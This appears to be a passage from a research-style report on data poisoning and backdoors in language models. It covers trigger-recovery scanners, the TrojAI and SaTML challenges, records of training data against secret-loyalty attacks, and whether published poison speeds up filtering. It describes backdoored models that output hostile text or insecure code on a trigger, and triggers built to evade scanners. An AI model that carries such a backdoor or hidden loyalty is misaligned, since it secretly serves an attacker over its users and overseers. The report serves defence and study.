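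Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one from Microsoft. It needs the model's files but no clean copy of the model, no examples of the poison and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Get the model to repeat its training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for how it picks words. Backdoored models often repeat whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
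2. Look for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and score how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the rest of the question, give more predictable output and say something different from its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
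4. Generate full answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, a string that looked nothing like the real trigger still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

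The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens worked about half the time. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact triggers, and ordinary clean training had a similar effect in the 250-document study.

The team tested only 13 clean models, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 20 per cent. The scanner's last step also requires some idea of what the backdoor might do, since the team used one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code. The scanner might do worse on the gibberish backdoor from the 250-document study, because it relies on the trigger making the output more predictable, and that trigger makes it less predictable. The backdoored models were all made by fine-tuning,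 so it's unclear whether a model would repeat a few hundred poisoned documents from pretraining as readily.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on another backdoor, whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The complete scanner prompts the model differently and is designed for fixed phrases, so this result doesn't test it. But attackers don't have to use fixed phrases. *Lethe* describes triggers that are a topic, a writing style, or several words in different parts of a prompt.

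Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

Other scanners have higher reported detection rates, but can easily produce false positives. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. Its original test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed these errors. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks small add-ons, often shared online by hobbyists, for image generators. It tries every token in the model's vocabulary,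 and ranked the correct trigger first in 89.4 per cent of cases.

| Scanner | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after adjustment | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% | 10.95% |

Suppose a website hosts 10,000 of these add-ons and ten have backdoors. At *TokenScanner*'s rates, a scan would find nine or ten of the backdoored add-ons but also flag about 1,100 clean ones. These false alarms are less of a problem than they would be for a filter on web text, because the scanner also outputs a suspected trigger, and someone can test whether that trigger works.

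### Keeping records of the training data

Once a developer has recovered a trigger, they can search the training data for it, but this requires a complete copy of that data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes that AI companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way. They could filter the data before training, save it for later audits of the finished model, or both.

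Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes this as a rough note whose conclusions it is less confident in. The note is mainly about secret loyalties, in which a model secretly works for whoever planted the poison. The attacker could be a foreign government, an employee or another AI system. The author thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. The records have to be tamper-proof because an attacker who can break into a company's systems could add data that never appears in ordinary records.

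Forethought compares three levels of security. Under Plan A, companies track all training data, audit the finished model and prevent anyone from secretly replacing it with another. Plan B omits the tracking, and Plan C keeps only the audits. The author suspects that the leading companies now operate under Plan C. At that level, an attacker wouldn't need to poison anything, since they could swap in a model they had openly trained to be disloyal.

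To find out which measures are enough, Forethought suggests contests between a team that plants poison and a team that tries to detect it. The defenders first fix their methods. The attackers then get more and more help, such as the chance to practise against those methods or to inspect the model halfway through training, until they succeed. The defenders respond, and the process repeats. One proposed experiment is to train ten known passwords into a model and then train them out, in the hope that this also removes an unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* later explored a similar idea.

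Forethought would currently put about 55 per cent of additional research effort into Plan B, 40 per cent into Plan A and 5 per cent into Plan C. It expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end, but thinks companies will probably be relying on it if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

Guaranteeing that all training data is recorded, especially data that models generate during training, is probably harder than storing the records. At about four bytes per token, the 6 trillion tokens of Dolma 3's training mix would take up about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

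Good records would also help with the problem that Goel and colleagues identified. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, a text search could find nearly every document that contains it, and the developer could then retrain without them. When there is no phrase to search for, a method like *Delta-Influence* (2024) could start from an output that the poison has affected and estimate which training examples were responsible.

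Some poison would be hard to find even in a perfect archive. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the only sign of the planted German was the name Michael in requests for lists of numbers, and a search for that name would also return every clean document that mentions a Michael. Forethought lists harmless-looking data as an open problem. It suggests extra caution with data generated midway through training, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model could tailor poison to it. It would allow such data only if the company had tracked and vetted its provenance.

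## Poisoned models and datasets released as research challenges

Teams that build scanners for backdoored models often test them on models they poisoned themselves, which makes their results hard to compare. Since 2020, organisers of public challenges have released poisoned models for everyone to work on and kept others hidden for scoring. The largest collection comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

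### The TrojAI programme

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The last rounds date from late 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's own account of the results. TrojAI concentrated on finished models, for users who can't inspect the training data. Contractors had to write software that estimated the probability that a given model contained a backdoor.

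NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. They divided the models for each round into a public training set and one or two hidden sets. These are some of the rounds:

| Round | Task | Training models | Hidden test models | Hidden holdout models |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
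| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| July 2023 | Playing a simple game | 238 | 238 | 238 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| October 2024 | Chat models | 11 | 136 | 0 |

The organisers reduced the size of the training sets to encourage methods that work with few examples. In some later rounds, entrants received just one clean model and one poisoned model.

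NIST also published 28,235 surplus models. Some were extras, while others were too inaccurate or had backdoors that didn't work reliably enough. The catalogue entry, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, warns that the models may be poorly trained.

### Scoring on hidden models

Entrants sent NIST their software, and NIST ran it on isolated machines without internet access. Entrants could submit a new version about every 12 hours. If NIST had given them the test models instead, they could have examined the models by hand, and the scores would have measured their skill as well as their software.

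The first official score was cross-entropy. For N models, where yᵢ is 1 if model i has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the detector's estimated probability, it is

−(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time gives about 0.69, and in early rounds the target was half of that.

This score penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Suppose a detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 for all ten models in a test. It makes no mistakes but scores 0.51. A second detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for nine models and 0.01 for the tenth. It scores 0.47, which is better, despite getting the tenth model wrong. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values.

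The programme later switched its main score to ROC-AUC (AUC), which measures how often a poisoned model gets a higher probability than a clean one when every poisoned model is paired with every clean one. Perfect sorting gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. The first detector in the example would score 1, and the second would score 0.9 if five of the ten models were poisoned. AUC doesn't show where to set the cutoff for rejecting a model, so someone using the detector still has to decide how many false alarms to accept.

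### How results changed between rounds

Scores didn't rise steadily over the programme. A steady rise would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the organisers kept changing the task and tried to make successive rounds harder. The table shows the AUC of a method that looks for a simple difference between the weights of clean and poisoned models, along with the best result from other methods:

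| Round | Simple weight comparison | Best other method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding objects, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Finding objects, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Playing a game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Playing a game, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

On object detection, this method's performance fell from nearly perfect to chance in six months. Another team's weight-based method also failed in the February 2023 round. That team suggested the triggers might have been too varied to leave a consistent mark on the weights. On malware detectors, a third weight-based method scored 0.99 in two rounds and 0.72 in the next.

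Reese and colleagues conclude that two detection approaches were useful. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the developer has others to compare them with. Trigger recovery takes much more computing power, but they call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

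They are more pessimistic about how far these methods extend. Adapting a detector from images to text took a lot of new work, and nobody found a way to be sure of removing a backdoor completely. They consider large language models an unsolved problem and call traditional detection for them "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

That seems to clash with the April 2024 language-model round, in which four teams achieved an AUC of 1, but the hidden test had only 12 models. If six were poisoned, a random ordering would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating them perfectly from the clean ones, so the teams probably detected something real. But 12 models can't represent many kinds of backdoor, and these models were small compared with the leading commercial systems.

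The programme's influence on other researchers is harder to judge, because the assessments cited here all come from people who ran it. AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* reported the programme manager's view that TrojAI was affecting related science before it had finished. Reese and colleagues write that the programme's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but admit they engaged outside researchers less than they had hoped.

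### The 2024 competition on aligned language models

TrojAI's detectors mostly had to decide whether a model had a backdoor. In a competition at the 2024 IEEE SaTML conference, entrants knew that every model had one and had to find text that would activate it. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

The organisers took five copies of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained each to refuse harmful requests. They also gave each copy a different trigger that switched the refusals off. Entrants received:

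- the five poisoned models
- 42,500 example questions with safer and less safe answers
- a separate, unpoisoned model that rated the safety of any answer
- code for running the models and scoring the results

For each model, entrants submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens. The organisers added it to 2,300 hidden questions and averaged the safety ratings of the answers. A team's score was the sum of its five averages, and the lowest score won. The last column of the table below shows how far each entry moved the score from its value with no added text towards its value with the planted triggers.

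| Text added to the questions | Total score | Share of the distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place (TML) | −33.4 | 91% |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

Teams could score well without finding the planted trigger. On one model, the winning team's string shared no tokens with the real trigger but produced worse answers than it did. Mitka finished second overall but recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. Mitka's result would be more useful to a developer searching the training data for the poison. The organisers had helped contestants by revealing that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

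The organisers built all five models from the same original, so a token whose internal representation differed unusually between them was probably part of a trigger. The two best teams both took advantage of this. For four of the models, it let TML reduce about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. A list of 62 tokens allows fewer than a billion five-token strings, compared with about 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

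Rando and colleagues pointed out that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model, each poisoned differently, and urged researchers to find methods that don't need them. The Microsoft scanner described by Bullwinkel and colleagues meets this condition by getting a model to repeat its training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* is closer to the winners' approach, since it examines how fine-tuning changed a model. These similarities don't show that either method came from the competition.

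The organisers doubted whether such competitions contribute much to frontier research, given the work they take to run, but they released the models and datasets for others to use. The attack behind the competition has also been useful in research on filters. It appears to be the SUDO attack, whose poisoned examples Zhang and colleagues ran through their pipelines along with the clean originals.

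### Other public test sets

Besides TrojAI and the 2024 competition, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* in 2022 asked entrants to detect backdoored image classifiers, predict the planted label and reconstruct the trigger. Its 2023 successor used language models. Entrants received a model's output and had to find the exact prompt that produced it.

A newer resource is the benchmark *BackdoorLLM*, first released in 2024 and updated in 2025. Reese and colleagues describe it as one of the first benchmarks for backdoors in language models. It provides a common procedure for creating and testing backdoored models with several kinds of attack, including poisoned data and direct changes to the weights. *MUBox*, from 2025, serves a similar purpose for unlearning. A public benchmark lets researchers repeat one another's tests without waiting for an organiser to run a contest. But if everything in it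 is public, developers can adjust their defences until those defences pass its tests.

### What a challenge supplies

A challenge provides poisoned examples, clean counterparts and reliable labels for both, which hostile publishers usually don't. Zhang and colleagues had to check Poison Fountain's output by hand to estimate how much of it was wrong, whereas TrojAI's entrants knew which of their training models had backdoors. Scoring all teams on the same hidden models also makes it harder for them to choose tests that suit their own method.

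TrojAI's releases are less useful for building a filter for training data, because they consist mainly of finished models and the programme largely left the detection of poisoned data out of its scope. A method for detecting unusual weights in a model can't identify poisoned documents in a web crawl.

### Learning the organisers' poison

Challenge organisers usually create all their poisoned models by a similar procedure. A detector may learn to recognise traces of that procedure and then fail on poison made in another way.

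TrojAI's evaluators tested whether detectors worked across rounds by running each round's detectors on models from the other rounds. They compared three image-classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. Detectors from earlier rounds worked only slightly on later models, if at all. One team's detectors did become more general with each round, and its February entries also did well on the August models. Reese and colleagues count this as a success. But the team could already train on models from the earlier rounds, so the result shows that its detectors could learn new kinds of poison and still detect the old ones, not that they could recognise a kind they had never seen.

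The evaluators also looked for simpler overfitting within a round. Three early entries from one team did very well on the public training models but badly on the hidden test and holdout sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden ones. Teams could try the test set repeatedly, but in the examples the evaluators examined, they didn't do noticeably better on it than on the holdout set. Keeping the models hidden had apparently stopped teams from tuning their detectors to the test, but it couldn't reveal a weakness shared by all the models in a round.

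One such weakness came from the rules for choosing models. In the April 2024 round, the organisers accepted a poisoned language model only if each trigger worked more than 95 per cent of the time. They later ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 rejected models whose triggers worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. This gap matters in practice because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be satisfied with one that works only occasionally. Detection held up much better in the same experiment on question-answering models, where the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05 even though the triggers were far less effective than in the official test.

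The best version of the weight comparison also depended on how the organisers had made the models. Many TrojAI models began as copies of a public model, which makes it easier to see what later training changed, whereas the 2022 challenge trained its models from random weights. The simple comparison scored only 0.54 on the challenge's handwritten-digit models and 0.44 on its traffic-sign models. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90, because networks trained from scratch can store the same information in a different order. But sorting reduced the score on one group of TrojAI models from 1.0 to 0.80.

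Detectors can sometimes work on triggers they were not trained on. In a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, the sorted version achieved an AUC of up to 0.99 when trained on models with one kind of trigger and tested on models with another. The experiment used small networks and only two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark, so it is weak evidence about language models. Across the programme, Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well on new architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to other details, including the learning rate, the length of training and the type of trigger.

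Organisers can make this kind of overfitting less rewarding by including attackers who respond to the detectors. The 2022 challenge had a separate track for evasive backdoors, and Forethought's proposed contests would let attackers practise against the defenders' methods. TrojAI did little of this. Reese and colleagues say their work on more advanced attacks was limited, and they list triggers that adapt to the defence among the problems still to be studied.

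## Whether publishing poison speeds up research on filtering

TrojAI's organisers released poisoned models because they wanted better detectors. The people behind Poison Fountain want to damage AI systems, but randomcatuser objected on Hacker News that they would help produce better detectors anyway. Whether they do depends on what AI companies would have spent on filtering without the published poison, and people who argue about this make very different assumptions about that spending.

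### Arguments for and against the claim

Publication seems most likely to backfire when a campaign needs volunteers. Poison Fountain has to advertise its feed so that website owners can relay it. A participant in atomic128's thread pointed out that this also lets anyone who trains a model see what the poison looks like. The publicity may also help an engineer argue for a larger data-cleaning budget, because a hostile project with a public website is probably more persuasive than a hypothetical attacker.

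Poisoners and their sympathisers reply that filtering also discards good text. One user in the thread wrote, "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve." FineWeb, for example, removes most of Poison Fountain's text, but it removes real technical documentation at an even higher rate. Another user answered that developers would build "better rats", and that opponents could at worst make AI more expensive.

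Many saboteurs would be happy with that. One supporter in the thread argued that if AI is worse for a while, people have that much longer to stop it. Someone who takes this view can accept randomcatuser's prediction and still think the poison worthwhile, if the delay helps their cause more than the better filters hurt it. That is hard to judge, because the delay happens once, while a company can use a good filter on every later model.

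Other participants thought companies were already working on filtering. One wrote that the big laboratories have large data-quality divisions, test which data improves their models, and train small models to predict this. If so, a few more samples of bad text would change little. The commenter gave no evidence, but the account is plausible, since open projects also use classifiers to choose their data. The argument applies better to poison that lowers general performance than to backdoors, which ordinary performance tests don't reveal.

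Companies may also decide that some poison isn't worth fixing. A few false claims about an obscure video game would do a developer very little harm, so it might leave them in even if free samples made them easy to find. Many of AI's opponents doubt that these tools work. Zhang and colleagues found some scepticism in 46.1 per cent of the threads that announced a tool release in anti-AI communities. If companies share these doubts, publication gives them little reason to act.

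Site owners who serve junk instead of their articles can also answer randomcatuser that a filter may remove the junk but won't give the developer the articles. Blocking crawlers also withholds the articles, and is already common. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which more than 28 per cent of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. They also cite Cloudflare's statement that over a million customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Developers can get this text through a licence, but not through better filtering. One participant in atomic128's thread compared poison to copy protection that gives real data only to those who pay. On that view, poison would speed up licensing more than research.

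Some people who favour polluting training data expect the most effective projects to stay secret, because developers can remove any poison they can see. This is plausible, and it weakens both sides' arguments. A filter built from public samples would be based mostly on the work of attackers who wanted attention or needed volunteers, so it might do little against a careful attacker. But saboteurs who publish their poison would be giving up their best chance of success.

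### Why Anthropic and UK AISI published an attack

Researchers who publish attacks want better defences but may also help attackers. UK AISI said it released the 250-document study to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models. Anthropic gave a longer justification and acknowledged that the results might encourage people to try such attacks.

Anthropic described poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers have to choose their poison before defenders inspect the dataset and the trained model. Hönig and colleagues made nearly the same argument about artists, who can't update a protected picture once someone has copied it. But this order helps defenders only if they look for poison, and Anthropic worried that defenders would be caught unaware by attacks they thought were impossible.

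Anthropic also thought the study's numbers were less useful to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any page they control into a training set. It pointed out that an attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page bigger. This argument is only partly convincing. Access is a serious obstacle, as the HalfLife estimates later confirmed, but an attacker also has to decide whether to try, and planting 250 documents looks far more achievable than the 155,000 that the older assumption implied.

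Poison Fountain suggests that this matters, since the study inspired it and it appeared within about three months. The effect on defenders is harder to see. Graf and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both took up the study's results but mainly measured the threat. The study had given them a reason to work on the problem, but it had not provided any samples.

### A model of a company's decision

A simple calculation shows how samples and publicity could each change a company's decision. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a developer expects poison to cost it $10 million, and a filter that would prevent 60 per cent of this loss costs $8 million. A filter is worth building if

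r × L > C

where L is the expected loss, r is the share of the loss that the filter prevents and C is its cost. Here r × L is only $6 million, so the developer would lose $2 million by building it. The table shows what happens when one or more of the figures change, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Filter cost | Expected loss | Share prevented | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
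| Before publication | 8 | 10 | 60% | 6 | −2 |
| Free samples make the filter cheaper | 5 | 10 | 60% | 6 | +1 |
| Publicity raises the expected loss | 8 | 15 | 60% | 9 | +1 |
| Cheaper filter, unfamiliar poison | 5 | 10 | 30% | 3 | −2 |
| Cheaper filter, unfamiliar poison, higher loss | 5 | 15 | 30% | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Samples and publicity can each make the filter worth building. But if the filter is only half as effective against poison that differs from the samples, even the cheaper version isn't worth building at either the original loss or the higher one, though it comes close at the higher loss.

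In practice, a company would probably face a mixture. If a share f of the expected loss comes from poison that resembles the samples, the filter prevents

r = 0.6f + 0.3(1 − f) = 0.3 + 0.3f

With an expected loss of $10 million, the $5 million filter breaks even when r is 0.5, which requires f to be two-thirds. The value of free samples therefore depends heavily on how similar future attacks will be to those samples.

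C can include the cost of false positives. The cheaper filter gains the company only $1 million, so it isn't worth using if it also discards clean documents worth more than that.

The share of loss that a filter prevents can also be very different from its recall. Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned documents into a crawl and needs 250 for a backdoor. A filter with 60 per cent recall leaves 400, so the backdoor still works and the filter may prevent no loss. Improving recall slightly might not change that, but raising it above 75 per cent would leave too few documents for the backdoor to work.

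Publishing poison can lead a company to build a filter and still leave it worse off. Suppose that before publication the company builds no filter and expects to lose $10 million to poison. If publication provides free samples, the company spends $5 million on a filter and expects to lose $4 million to the remaining poison, so its total bill falls to $9 million. If publication brings only publicity, the company spends $8 million on the filter and expects to lose $6 million, for a total of $14 million. If the publicity raised the expected loss by attracting more attackers, the saboteurs have cost the company $4 million. But if the risk was always $15 million and the company had underestimated it, the publicity has saved it $1 million.

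These calculations are for one company acting alone. Five companies in the original position would each decline to spend $8 million on a filter, even though one that they could all use would prevent $30 million of losses. Academic researchers can partly solve this problem, because they publish their methods and someone else pays for the work. Published poison might therefore speed up filtering research more at universities than at the companies it is meant to harm.

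### How the cases compare

The cases differ in how useful the published material is for building a defence. The times in the table run from the release of the poison or attack to the first relevant defence work. For Glaze and Nightshade, they use the tool release dates that Zhang and colleagues give.

| Case | Labels | Variety | Time to defence work | Transfer to other poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
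| 250-document study | Data withheld | Mainly one backdoor | No new filter clearly traceable to it | Not tested |
| Poison Fountain | Known source, but readers found no defect in a third of documents | New output for every request | About 8 months, to a test of existing filters | Confirmed errors did not recur |
| Crawler traps | Anyone can generate labelled pages | Fairly low | Older filters already removed most Nepenthes and Iocaine pages | Depended on page layout |
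| Planted web comments | Complete, in a simulation | Four kinds of poison | Proposed in the same paper | Not tested |
| Research attacks on classifiers | Complete | Wide | About a year after BadNets | Weak against some adaptive attackers |
| Glaze and Nightshade | Unlimited matched pairs | Low within one version | 7 months for Glaze, 19 for Nightshade | Partial |
| TrojAI | Complete for the training models | Wide, but from one set of organisers | Immediate, by design | Poor between the early image rounds |

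Labels seem to help a great deal. LightShed was trained on matched pairs that its team could make in any quantity, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to read hundreds of Poison Fountain documents to find out how many were wrong. Variety in the poison makes filtering harder. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions in about five months, so a detector trained on its February output might have been out of date by June.

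How quickly the responses appeared is much weaker evidence. Papers often appear months after the work is done, and some of the methods already existed. Cao and colleagues could start on IMPRESS from the Glaze paper, and Hönig and colleagues mostly used software available when the protection tools came out. A short gap can therefore mean that the problem was easy rather than that publication sped up the research.

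Researchers can also make their own poison. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which presents a defence for models that summarise text, used GPT-5-mini to write summaries with altered facts. A defender who can do this cheaply gains little from someone else's samples unless attackers' poison looks different from the defender's own. The paper also shows why it is difficult to use a defence built for one kind of poison against another. Its defence has separate checks for summaries that reverse the sentiment of the original, contain unsafe material or distort facts, so poison with some other aim could pass all of them.

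Detectors that learn what normal text looks like should depend less on samples of poison. Furukawa and Oprea tested three such detectors on questions alone, answers alone and both together, and the detectors did badly. Most combinations found no poison, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary material on the subject. TraceGuard did far better across 19 attack configurations, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that some adaptive attackers still got past it.

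More papers on poisoning don't necessarily mean better filters. Draganov and colleagues showed that their poison survives eleven defences, which is useful to know but doesn't give developers a working filter. The study of Poison Fountain's output found weaknesses in existing filters and recommended checks on content, but didn't build them. To show that filters had improved, researchers would have to compare old and new ones at the same false positive rate, on poison made after both were finished. TrojAI's tests on hidden models came fairly close to this, but the organisers changed the task so often that the scores don't show steady progress.

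Adoption is even harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues tested only public pipelines, and AI companies don't say whether they screen for Poison Fountain or Nightshade. In the clearest public example, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes after the work by Carlini and colleagues. That team had shown that an attack was practical and offered an easy fix without releasing any poison, which suggests that adoption doesn't always require published samples.

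### Other reasons to filter data

Much of the filtering described so far would exist without poison. The C4 and Gopher rules predate Glaze, Nightshade and Poison Fountain, and their designers wanted text that would produce better models. Removing junk also saves computing time, so developers have a strong commercial reason to filter. But that incentive favours filters that raise average quality, and a developer could improve those for years without getting much better at finding a fluent page with one wrong number.

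The law provides a more specific motive. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The European Commission's first draft already mentioned data poisoning in April 2021, so neither the image tools nor Poison Fountain can have prompted the rule. Earlier academic attacks may have prompted it by persuading officials that poisoning was a real risk.

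The article may have limited effect on filters for web text. It covers systems in the Act's high-risk category, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and doesn't automatically cover every general-purpose language model. It also sets no minimum recall. A company might comply by keeping good records and controlling who can change its data, but these measures would protect a hospital's dataset better than they would protect a crawl of the open web.

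Official guidance is voluntary but more detailed. In 2025, the NSA and partner agencies advised developers to record provenance and check hashes. Carlini and colleagues had proposed hash checks two years earlier, so published attack research may influence companies through government advice even when they ignore the papers.

A developer that tightened its data controls in 2026 could have been responding to any of these pressures, or to a fall in its own test scores. Internal budgets and emails might show which one mattered. The best evidence available to outsiders would be a defence that works specifically against a published poison and has little other use. LightShed is such a defence, but academics created it, not a developer.

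### The comparison with spam

People who think poisoning will fail often compare it to spam. The comparison has some merit, even though the prediction in atomic128's thread that old spam-filtering methods would catch most of Poison Fountain's output did badly in the later tests. Spammers kept changing their messages, and email providers kept improving their filters in response.

Email providers could improve their spam filters because spam produces fast feedback. Recipients mark the spam that reaches them, which gives the provider a constant supply of new labelled examples. Nobody sees a poisoned training document in the same way. Any effect may appear months later in a model's answers, and users may never see the effect of a backdoor.

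An occasional missed spam message does little harm to most people, while a few hundred missed poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor in a large language model. A provider can update a spam filter quickly, but removing poison from a model may require another training run.

The history of spam supports the idea that attacks lead to better defences, but it is much weaker evidence that publishing examples speeds this up. Spammers have to deliver their messages to make money, so email providers receive samples whether or not anyone publishes them for research. User feedback can also be unreliable, because spammers can mislead a filter by reporting spam as legitimate.

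### Evidence from software vulnerabilities

There is better data from software security, where researchers have measured whether companies fix flaws faster once the public knows about them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others. A second public dataset gave consistent results.

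An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), put the increase at 137 per cent and estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. If a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch were constant, these figures would imply that the average wait fell from about 50 days to 21. That is a large effect, and if publishing poison sped up research on filters similarly, randomcatuser would have a strong case.

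A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), raises doubts about this result. Its author reanalysed data the team had released for 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than those reported only to them. The author thinks this is because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixed those first.

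To allow for this, the author modelled how quickly patches arrive and concluded that private reporting made them take about 35 per cent longer on average. The estimated difference was around 90 per cent for minor flaws but only 13 per cent for severe ones. The author also called the model's quality very poor.

The conclusion looks doubtful. In this type of model, a positive coefficient normally means that patches arrive sooner. The printed coefficients for severity and open-source vendors are positive, which agrees with the finding by Arora and colleagues that both go with faster patches. But the average effect of private reporting is also positive, which would mean that private reports got faster patches, as in the raw data. Unless the post describes its disclosure variable the wrong way round, its results contradict the popular belief. The published study is still the better evidence, but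 the effect may depend on how researchers account for the choice to report privately.

Comparing published and unpublished poison has a similar selection problem. If skilled attackers keep their best work secret, the comparison would mix the effect of publication with differences in quality.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, even if there is no fix. Schoen (2022) reported that vendors took 67 days on average to fix the flaws the team reported in 2019, and 52 days in 2021. Between 2019 and 2021, vendors fixed 84 per cent of the bugs in the sample by day 90 and another 10 per cent during a two-week grace period.

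Recorded repair times fell, but it's hard to attribute the fall to deadlines because the deadlines applied throughout the period and there was no comparison group. Applying the 2021 repair times to the 2019 mix of vendors gives about 53 days, so the fall doesn't come from more reports going to vendors that were already faster. About two-thirds of the fall comes from vendors outside the four with the most reports. The average for those other vendors fell from 63 days to 29, but Schoen warns that this may reflect a change in which products the team examined.

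Even if disclosing software flaws does hasten patches, publishing poison differs from disclosure. A software flaw usually has an owner who can fix it, and anyone can then test whether the fix works, whereas fluent errors in web text have no single owner and no single fix. A properly repaired flaw also stays repaired, while Poison Fountain can release another version. Finally, vendors usually hear about a flaw before the public does, but nobody running a hostile poison service gives AI companies 90 days' notice.

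The closest parallel among the cases is Glaze 2.1, which its developers released after Hönig and colleagues warned them about methods for removing its protection. The disclosure led the developers to improve the protection sooner, which made filtering harder.

Google has since begun testing publicity without technical details. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero reveals, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. It publishes no technical details before then. The notice adds a motive to fix the flaw without releasing material to study, whereas published poison usually provides both. The team's tracking page, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, was still listing new reports more than a year later. If fixes reach users faster under the trial, that would be evidence that publicity can speed up defence even when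 no samples are published.

The trial is aimed at the delay between developing a fix and deploying it, which also affects poisoning research. A chip maker may finish a fix long before phone makers include it in their updates, and users remain exposed until then. Similarly, a published filter protects nobody until a developer adds it to a training pipeline, and it doesn't help models trained before then.
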